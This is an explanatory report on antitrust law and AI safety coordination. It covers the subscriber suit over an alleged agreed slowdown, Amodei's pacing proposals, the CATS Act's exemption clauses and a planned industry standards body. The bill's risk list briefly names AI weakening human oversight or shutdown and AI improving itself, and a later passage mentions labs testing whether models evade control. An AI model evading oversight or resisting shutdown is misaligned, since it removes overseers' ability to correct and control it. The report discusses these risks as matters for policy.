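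The plaintiffs treat the September statements as forming a contract, with Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's response as the acceptance, and Lehane's statement as confirmation that the work had begun. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. This is less surprising given that plaintiffs normally get a company's internal documents only after a judge has let the case go forward. Until then, subscribers have little to work with beyond what executives say in public.

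The complaint sensibly doesn't accuse the labs of faking their concern about safety. Sincere concern would be a poor defence after the engineers' case, so the plaintiffs would gain little by taking on the burden of proving a bad motive.

The strongest part of the complaint is the order of events. Amodei said that some coordination would need a waiver. No waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the labs to slow down. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating and that it was legally risky, but went ahead anyway.

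But each of these statements has an innocent reading. A person who asks for permission to coordinate may not have started coordinating. Altman's refusal to wait could mean that OpenAI would join a pact without legal cover, or that it would slow down on its own, which requires no cover. Lehane was talking about work on AI safety, which could be anything from sharing jailbreaks to setting release dates, and he didn't name SpaceXAI as a partner. If publicly approving of the essay made a company part of an agreement, Microsoft would presumably be part of it too, but the plaintiffs haven't sued Microsoft.

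The terms of the supposed agreement are also unclear. The public statements contain no maximum speed, no date and no list of models to hold back. The most definite promise, made by two of the labs, is to admit outside evaluators, which a lab can do without delaying anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The labs will probably argue that they read the same essay, watched the same incident and reached similar conclusions.

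Economic theory doesn't settle which reading is right. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or hold back can depend on what they expect of each other. A chief executive who announces that a slowdown is necessary can change those expectations without making a deal with anyone, but to an outsider this looks almost the same as an offer and an acceptance. If courts treated such announcements as agreements, labs would lose one of the few ways they have of encouraging restraint, but always treating them as harmless would let companies form a cartel through public statements.

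The plaintiffs have a harder time proving harm. They contend that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The theory is reasonable, because people who pay every month for a chatbot expect it to get better. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and triple damages would come to $360 million. But proving the $1 loss would require an estimate of how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and nobody can predict next year's models very well. Even under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would have to show a loss of their own to collect damages.

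The timing makes it harder to prove that the labs had slowed down. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, although the joint work that Lehane described had started earlier. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. His November essay described AI overtaking people in one field after another and everything happening faster, which also makes a slowdown harder to prove.

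An injunction might be more useful to the plaintiffs than damages, but it could do little about the pace of AI. A court can forbid the labs to agree on a pace, but it can't sensibly order them to invent things sooner, and each lab would remain free to go slowly by itself. The wording of an injunction would matter a great deal to ordinary safety work. An order that banned "coordination on AI safety" in general terms could deter labs from sharing warnings about attacks. The 1969 settlement with American carmakers even restricted how they dealt with regulators. The subscribers seem to want something narrower, since they say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation.

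The public statements suggest an agreement but are weak evidence of one, and even weaker evidence of harm. Stronger evidence would most likely come from the several weeks of joint work, because internal messages would show whether the labs discussed speed or just safety methods. The case appears to be at an early stage, since the news coverage dates from September and there is no sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

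### A delay imposed by law

In November Amodei returned to the subject with a plan that relies much less on agreement among the labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier in general. Government could block risky training. A lab with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

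A wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model in its own research would give evaluators time to examine the model before it contributes to a successor. That successor might be far more capable, since the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 40 to 70 percent in that time at the pace METR has measured. The lab could still release the model to customers during the wait, because the limit applies to the lab's own research.

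A legal duty removes most of the antitrust problem because the labs no longer have to agree on anything. Section 1 punishes agreements, and a company that obeys a binding law has not conspired with the other companies that obey it. Felstead makes this point about a statute that would require labs to stop development when a model crosses specified capability thresholds, and calls such a statute the cleanest solution. The statute would also replace the private arrangements that make a voluntary pause look like a cartel. The law would bind the labs, officials could collect the notices and check compliance, and the state would impose the penalties. A lab that had refused to join a voluntary pause would also have to stop.

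Some legal risk would remain. If the law required a wait of 60 days and the labs agreed among themselves to make it 90, they would have to defend the extra month as their own agreement. They might also have to defend meeting to agree on a convenient reading of a vague rule. Official encouragement would not be enough to protect them either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has advocated steps like Amodei's embedded evaluators across the industry, but each lab is free to refuse a recommendation, so labs could not claim that the government had forced them to act together.

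A legal duty would also help labs more in Europe than an American waiver, which would not bind the European Commission. Constantin observes that labs have no European authority to ask for one. A lab that held back a model worldwide because US law required it could at least tell European regulators that it had made no agreement with a rival.

The drawback is that lawmakers have to pass the law, which Felstead considers the least likely solution in the near term. They would also have to settle the same questions about thresholds, duration and disputes that labs would face in a private pause. If Congress gets them wrong, every lab is bound by the mistake until Congress amends the law. Still, one of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November preferred regulation in advance to any exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives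 would not lead them to make AI safe.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

A company that is ahead has an interest in asking everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting Anthropic set the pace. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei published his essay, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public after two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was evidently not worried enough to delay the sale.

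*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) more bluntly calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would be using regulation for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Amodei gave critics some support when he said that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An antitrust lawyer could read that as a promise that every lab would keep its competitive position.

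Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it works. If every lab has to slow down by the same proportion, their ranking stays much the same and a challenger has less chance of overtaking. If a lab has to stop only when its model crosses a danger threshold, the leader will usually get there first and have to wait while weaker rivals catch up. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is closer to the second kind, although its rule about similar models would also stop any rival that was nearly level. Amodei's wait for much stronger models would probably also mainly affect leading labs.

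Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for safety. He also admits to a tension in the company's strategy, since a leading lab has more influence over the others but its lead speeds up the whole field. Outsiders can't easily check how much revenue Anthropic has given up, but they don't need to, because Karpf's objection is mostly to who would be in charge. He points out that supervisors inside banks have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators invited in by a lab can't do. This is a good argument against a voluntary pact among the leading labs, but a much weaker one against a law that the labs don't write and whose thresholds they don't control.

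### Would foreign rivals catch up?

If American labs slow down and Chinese labs don't, the American lead shrinks. Meserole told Congress that foreign models are four to six months behind. If so, a single delay of two to three months could use up between a third and three quarters of the lead, and a delay before every new generation could use up all of it. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up.

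Amodei's proposal would have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because the wait he proposes would restrict one use of a new model while the lab's other research continued. Part of the foreign labs' speed also seems to come from distilling American models, so they would have less to copy if releases slowed down. The objection still stands, because nobody knows how much of their progress in catching up depends on copying.

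Amodei largely accepts the concern. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, a lead over China is worth less, because whichever country builds powerful AI first may be unable to control it.

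The labs can't solve the problem of foreign competitors by inviting Chinese companies into their agreement, because a pause joined by more of the world's AI developers would work better but also suppress more competition. Governments can limit development with less legal trouble by negotiating limits with each other and imposing them on their own companies. There was little sign of this in September, when Parekh described both Washington and Beijing as declining Amodei's proposal. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about a dangerous model, but it would not require anyone to stop building one.

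## Should AI safety cooperation be exempt from competition law?

Congress has already exempted companies from antitrust law when they warn each other about cyberattacks. The proposed AI exemption would protect similar warnings, but it would also let rivals agree to delay their models, which is a much bigger exception to competition law.

### The cybersecurity precedent

By 2014, some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April, the Justice Department and the FTC published their joint statement to reassure companies that the law was no "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. But the law firm Venable pointed out in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that the statement did not create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which companies' conduct would be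 lawful or go unchallenged.

Congress provided that protection 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or defences against it, or help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. For example, a bank that discovers a network address used by hackers can share it with a rival bank. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

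Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the 2015 act does not permit price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The act also overrides state laws that restrict the sharing it authorises.

The 2015 act is in force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November 2025 until January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). President Trump signed another renewal on February 3, which also covered the period since the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap spending bill later moved the deadline from the end of September to December. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups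 urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

The dispute over renewal is about online speech, not competition. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

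There is little evidence of how much the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has achieved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in July 2025 that the government's implementation of the act had helped companies share threat information, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*. But the act also covers sharing with the government, so this finding doesn't isolate the exemption's effect.

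Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Established members may not depend much on the exemption, but the act has been in force for most of that time, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen without it. Just Security argues that the exemption may not have greatly changed what antitrust law allowed, but made the law much clearer.

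### What the CATS Act would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the CATS Act on July 23, 2026, with Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. It is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* begins by listing six risks. Companies could cooperate to prevent AI from:

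- being stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially helping someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to endanger security or public health
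- substantially weakening people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
- improving itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- being open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms or benefits one of the four countries

The bill's list of six risks covers security and loss of control but leaves out much of what labs call safety. For example, the bill would not protect a joint project to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm. Google's John Connell welcomed the bill, saying it would help with "standards and benchmarks", but only those that deal with the six risks would qualify.

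The bill's *information clause* lets companies exchange information or assistance relating to these risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so labs could lend each other researchers or pool computing power to test whether a model evades control. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

The *delay clause* lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI in order to reduce one of the six risks. Before they start, they must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department must keep the notice from the public.

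Both clauses require the companies to act for the "exclusive purpose" of security. The bill defines this to mean that other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do. A company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and met this test. If it fails, ordinary antitrust law applies, including triple damages.

The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction. Companies must prove their purpose to have any protection against one. Even then, the Attorney General can get an injunction by showing that the companies' conduct is reasonably likely to increase the overall security risk.

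The bill's information clause closely follows the 2015 act, but the bill as a whole departs from it in several ways. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff nevertheless describes the bill as tracking the act (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

| | 2015 act | CATS Act |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may exchange | Signs of cyber threats, defences and related help | Information and help relating to six AI risks |
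| Agreed delays | Not covered | Allowed after written notice |
| Required purpose | Cybersecurity | Exclusively AI security |
| Bar on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts | Applies to the whole act | Applies only to the information clause |
| Bar on exchanging customer lists and plans for future competition | Yes | No |
| Expiry date | Yes | None |

### Sharing signs of distillation

Suppose a lab finds 400 accounts sending it systematic prompts and suspects that a Chinese developer is copying its model. The lab sends two rivals the account details and hashes of the prompts. The bill counts systematic querying meant to copy a model as unauthorised access, so its sponsors clearly had this kind of case in mind.

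The labs may not know who runs the accounts, and a private Chinese company isn't necessarily owned, controlled or directed by the Chinese government. But the bill defines each risk as a "potential" for harm, so the labs could probably rely on a reasonable suspicion. They could also argue that a copy without safeguards might help someone build a weapon, and they would need an argument like that if the copier turned out to be an American start-up.

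The labs also want to protect their revenue, and a court might consider that a substantial purpose. They would have a good defence if their security teams exchanged only technical clues, but giving customers' names to sales departments would leave them with a poor one. A list of suspicious accounts is a kind of customer list, which may be why the bill drops the 2015 act's ban on exchanging customer lists.

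If the three labs also agree to close the accounts, they may be organising a boycott, which the information clause doesn't permit. The delay clause might suit them better because it covers limits on the "use" of AI and isn't subject to the bar on boycotts, but the labs would have to notify the Justice Department first. The bill would therefore give labs clearer permission to detect distillation together than to respond to it together.

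Daniel thinks the 2015 act's definitions could arguably already cover much of what AI companies need, but says they would benefit from an update to cover distillation attacks. For this kind of sharing, Congress may be able to get most of the benefit by amending that act.

### Delaying a release by 60 days

Suppose three labs find that their next models can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and agree not to release them for 60 days while they build safeguards. Today a court might well condemn the agreement as an output restriction without considering the danger. Under the CATS Act, the labs could send their notice and start the delay the same day.

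If a subscriber then sued, the labs would have to prove their purpose. Test results from before the agreement and records of their work on safeguards during the 60 days would help. But suppose one lab's model needed another 45 days of work anyway, and its executives had written to each other that the delay would stop rivals from launching first. A court would have to decide whether the commercial benefit was part of that lab's purpose or only a welcome side effect. The bill contains no test for distinguishing the two, and no rule on whether the other two labs would keep their protection if the third lost it.

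If all three labs proved their purpose, the subscriber couldn't win by showing that the delay had done more harm than good. Only the Attorney General could seek an injunction on the ground that the delay was making the country less safe, for example by letting a foreign rival catch up. An administration that disliked slowdowns could use this power to try to stop them, though it would have to persuade a judge.

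The delay clause also covers development and training, not just product launches. Because AI that improves itself is one of the six risks, labs could agree not to use their new models to build stronger ones for a while. Amodei wants the law to require such a wait. The bill would therefore legalise much of the slowdown that people argued about in September, although its sponsors present it mainly as a defence against foreign espionage. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), doesn't mention agreed delays.

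### The missing bar on price-fixing

The bill's bar on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts applies only to the information clause, though Banks's announcement describes it as if it covered the whole bill.

This probably doesn't make price-fixing legal. The delay clause protects agreements to delay or limit AI, and a promise to charge at least $30 a month does neither. Market allocation is harder to rule out. Two labs might each have a dangerous biology model and a dangerous computer security model, and agree that one will hold back its biology model and the other its security model. Each promise would limit a release and reduce a listed risk, but together they would leave each lab without a rival in one market.

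A court might infer that Congress meant to let two labs divide the field this way, since it barred market allocation under one clause and not the other. Or it might decide that labs that divided the field so neatly must have had a commercial purpose. Without an express bar, only the exclusive-purpose test would protect customers.

The drafters may have had a good reason for leaving the delay clause out of the bar. If three labs agree to sell a new model only to trusted customers for a month, they are already doing something close to a boycott, so applying the full bar could cancel much of the exemption. But labs don't need to fix prices or compare costs to delay a model, so Congress could extend the bar on those practices to the delay clause without weakening the clause.

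The bill also omits the 2015 act's ban on exchanging plans for future competition. Labs must discuss their release plans if they are to agree on a delay, but they seldom need to when they exchange warnings, so Congress could keep the ban for the information clause.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, and members often try to attach other measures to it. In June 2026, Latta proposed an AI exemption for the House version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) records that Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate on July 13, and that the Senate ordered it to lie on the table. Senators could still take it up later, because that order does not reject an amendment.

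Latta's version gave the government more control than the CATS Act does. Companies had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department before a delay, and they lost their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the CATS Act, the Attorney General has to convince a court. Latta's version would protect customers better, but a lab could start a delay lawfully and lose its protection partway through because an agency changed its mind.

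Both amendments protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay. By July 23, about five weeks later, the sponsors had broadened the exemption to protect agreements to delay. They also narrowed parts of the list of risks. For instance, self-improving AI now has to create a "substantial" risk of harm rather than a "reasonable" one.

According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. There is no sign that the exemption has become law, or that either chamber has acted on the CATS Act since its introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the CATS Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

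### Who wants an exemption?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust law discourages them from working together on security, according to Just Security. But Google is the only frontier lab that the two senators' offices list as a supporter of the bill. The other labs may have stayed off the list for reasons unrelated to the bill's contents.

The Law Reform Institute, which developed its own proposal for such a law in 2025 and advised the sponsors, makes the fullest case for the bill. Among other supporters, a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation stresses Chinese espionage, while Encode AI, an advocacy group, also worries about losing control of AI. These supporters could easily disagree about the delay clause, because someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China has less reason to want American labs to slow down.

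The government's 2026 inquiry into new collaboration guidelines drew requests for guidance on AI security from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Law Reform Institute, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. Rinehart also supports the CATS Act, so people who want guidance don't necessarily oppose a statute.

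Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce oppose an exemption. In November the Chamber asked them whether competing AI firms that slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need special protection, and the most common answer was that the firms don't need an exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert wanted prompt replies to companies' requests for business review letters. Another doubted that Congress could write a sensible exemption but also had little confidence in today's antitrust agencies. At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid "a slippery slope".

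The Chamber doesn't name the experts or give the number who held each view. It also asked them only about slowing or coordinating releases, so their answers count against the delay clause more than against the information clause.

Public officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption or openly hostile to it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubts the companies' sincerity. Mark (2026) reports in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* that two Senate Republicans criticised exemptions for AI companies on September 15, the day after Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse, but they don't oppose safety talks themselves and suggest a way to structure them until Washington offers better leadership.

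### Which arguments hold up?

The best argument for a statute is that agencies can't prevent private lawsuits. A statement of support from the Justice Department would not have stopped the four subscribers who sued in September. Guidance would still help, because labs' lawyers also worry about government enforcement, and the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. The Trump administration has promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so the agencies would have political support for guidance on at least that subject.

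Supporters are also right that existing procedures are too slow. A business review can take months, and a researcher who finds a jailbreak needs to warn other labs within days. The information clause requires no application or notice. Lawyers would still have to judge whether a project had an exclusively security purpose, which is easy for a report about hackers but hard for a training method that also improves the product.

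Opponents argue that existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. That is probably true of most warnings and technical reports, but if sharing them is already lawful, customers lose little when Congress confirms it with an exemption. The exemption would also test the labs' claim that legal risk keeps them silent. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI says companies that can share threats without that risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

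The delay clause, by contrast, would permit agreements that may well be illegal now. Whether the exemption applies depends on a company's motives, which outsiders can't easily discover, so Ferguson's doubts about the companies' sincerity carry more weight against this clause. The bill's burden of proof would apply only to companies that somebody sued, and a subscriber might never learn of an agreed delay because the notice is secret.

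Just Security gives a good example of a delay that might be worth allowing. A 2026 executive order asks labs to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to give officials longer, but each could fear losing customers if it alone did so. An agreement among the labs would solve this, though Congress could solve it more reliably by requiring the longer review.

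Some of the panel preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. This is a serious objection to a permanent exemption because AI is developing so quickly. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the CATS Act, but it could also leave labs unsure whether their protection will last. Companies covered by the 2015 act have faced that uncertainty for more than a year because of a dispute about social media. A fixed term of several years would give Congress time to see how labs used the exemption without making labs plan around a new deadline every few months.

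Congress should pass the information clause even without the delay clause. If it keeps the delay clause, it should at least limit how long a delay can last, let the Justice Department object before a delay begins, and require each notice to be published once the danger has passed. The department would need to answer within days, because a lab with a dangerous model and impatient customers may not wait much longer.

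## Can shared safety standards shut out smaller rivals?

Labs need no exemption from competition law to write a voluntary safety standard together. But such a standard can shut smaller companies out of a market if customers such as banks insist on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write safety standards for the most advanced models. Some people in the industry already fear that its standards will shut out smaller companies in this way.

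### How a standard can help or harm competition

Suppose 100 banks are each considering the same five chatbots. If every bank tests every chatbot, they run 500 tests. If they all trust one common test, five are enough, and the banks can compare the results. Small developers may gain the most. A bank might trust a famous lab because of its name, but a start-up has to prove that its model is safe, and it can get a certificate from a respected body faster than it can build a reputation.

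The trouble is that much of the cost of a certificate doesn't depend on a developer's size. A company needs specialists, paperwork and an outside audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose all this costs $20 million a year, and two developers each make a profit of 15 percent of revenue before paying it:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
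| Profit before the standard | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of the standard | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the standard | $2.98 billion | −$5 million |

The large developer can recover the cost by raising its prices 0.1 percent, but the small one would have to raise its prices 20 percent and would probably lose its customers. If the small developer closes and half its sales go to the large one, the large developer gains $50 million in revenue. Serving extra customers with an existing model is fairly cheap, so suppose $30 million of that is profit. After subtracting the $20 million cost of the standard, the large developer is $10 million better off. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Because of it, a company's willingness to pay for a strict rule is poor evidence that the rule benefits anyone else.

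The choice of test can also make a standard favour the companies that write it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the Claude models declined more factual questions than o3 but made fewer errors. A standard that counted only false answers would therefore favour Anthropic, and one that counted only correct answers would favour OpenAI. Engineers at either company could defend their preferred test in good faith, but a small developer with no vote would have to meet whatever standard they agreed on.

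Finally, a standards body can refuse to certify a product. Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, alleged that the American Gas Association had twice denied it a seal of approval without using objective tests. It also alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its heaters. Some of the association's members sold competing heaters. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.

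### How members have misused standards bodies

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a boiler safety code that 46 US states had adopted by the time the Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The code covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer competitor, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

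A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. After he and his colleagues discussed the matter with the subcommittee's chairman, their company wrote to the society to ask whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman drafted the reply, which suggested that such devices might be dangerous, and the society sent it on its own stationery. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

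The Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing from this, because the volunteer officials had acted with the authority their positions appeared to give them. The society chose these officials and could supervise them, and the Court thought the risk of paying damages would encourage it to do so.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with few changes. The code approved steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and Indian Head proposed adding plastic conduit. Before the association's 1980 meeting, Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote no. They recruited 230 people, including Allied employees who had nothing to do with electrical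 products and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies hadn't broken any of the association's rules, but a jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied argued that competitors may lawfully lobby governments together, and that it had in effect been doing so because governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome.

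So if a government adopts a safety standard that AI labs have written, the labs can't use its adoption to excuse how they wrote it. And if a lab's engineer uses a seat on a standards committee to declare a rival's safeguards inadequate, the standards body may have to pay damages. These rules are useful deterrents, but they work slowly. The Court ruled on Hydrolevel's case 11 years after the society sent its letter, and few AI start-ups could wait that long.

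### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan grew out of an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. He wanted an American body, paid for mainly by the industry, to test the most advanced models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), labs would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release, but the tests could later become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a similar body in June, with rules that a federal agency could veto.

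The idea was popular at first. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a White House version. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it as a middle option between free markets and direct government control. But Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it in public, according to an account in the Chinese financial press, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

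Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

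The Authority would have four main tasks:

- support tests of models by outside organisations before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into working standards
- decide what qualifies a person or organisation to audit a lab

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

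The group was considering several people as leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. For scientific adviser, it was considering Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 says the group hadn't yet contacted everyone on its list. It had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

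By early December, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened, or that the labs had settled its membership or filled its top jobs. The labs don't seem to regard it as a substitute for law. According to VandeHei and Allen's December 2 column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

### How it compares with FINRA

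FINRA is private, but its power comes from the government. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how bodies of this kind work and proposes one for AI. The reported plan for the Authority lacks most of the features that make FINRA a regulator.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Brokers have to join, and its rules bind them with the force of law | None; three companies are founding it |
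| Supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can add to, change or delete its rules | No government supervisor |
| Power to punish | It can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | Not announced |

A broker expelled from FINRA generally can't keep dealing with the public, whereas a lab that ignored the Authority could keep selling its models. This makes the Authority a weak safeguard against reckless labs, but also limits how much the Authority can harm small ones.

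The consortium could become more powerful without changing its own rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers couldn't fine anyone, but its boiler code affected Hydrolevel because states and customers relied on it. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. Cloud providers, of which Google is one of the largest, could also decide to host only certified models.

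In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", that calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Somebody has to decide who counts as an independent auditor, and if the Authority does, its founders will help choose who inspects them and perhaps their rivals.

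Government supervision would protect smaller companies as well as the public. A small broker that thinks a proposed FINRA rule is unfair can object to the SEC before the SEC approves it, but a small AI developer with the same complaint about the Authority could only appeal to the people who wrote the rule, or sue. Supervision could also help protect the labs from antitrust liability. Thomas wants Congress to combine a supervised body with an antitrust exception for safety work. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Without either, antitrust law would treat the Authority like any other agreement among competitors, though the 2004 law on standards bodies might give it some protection if its procedures were open and balanced enough.

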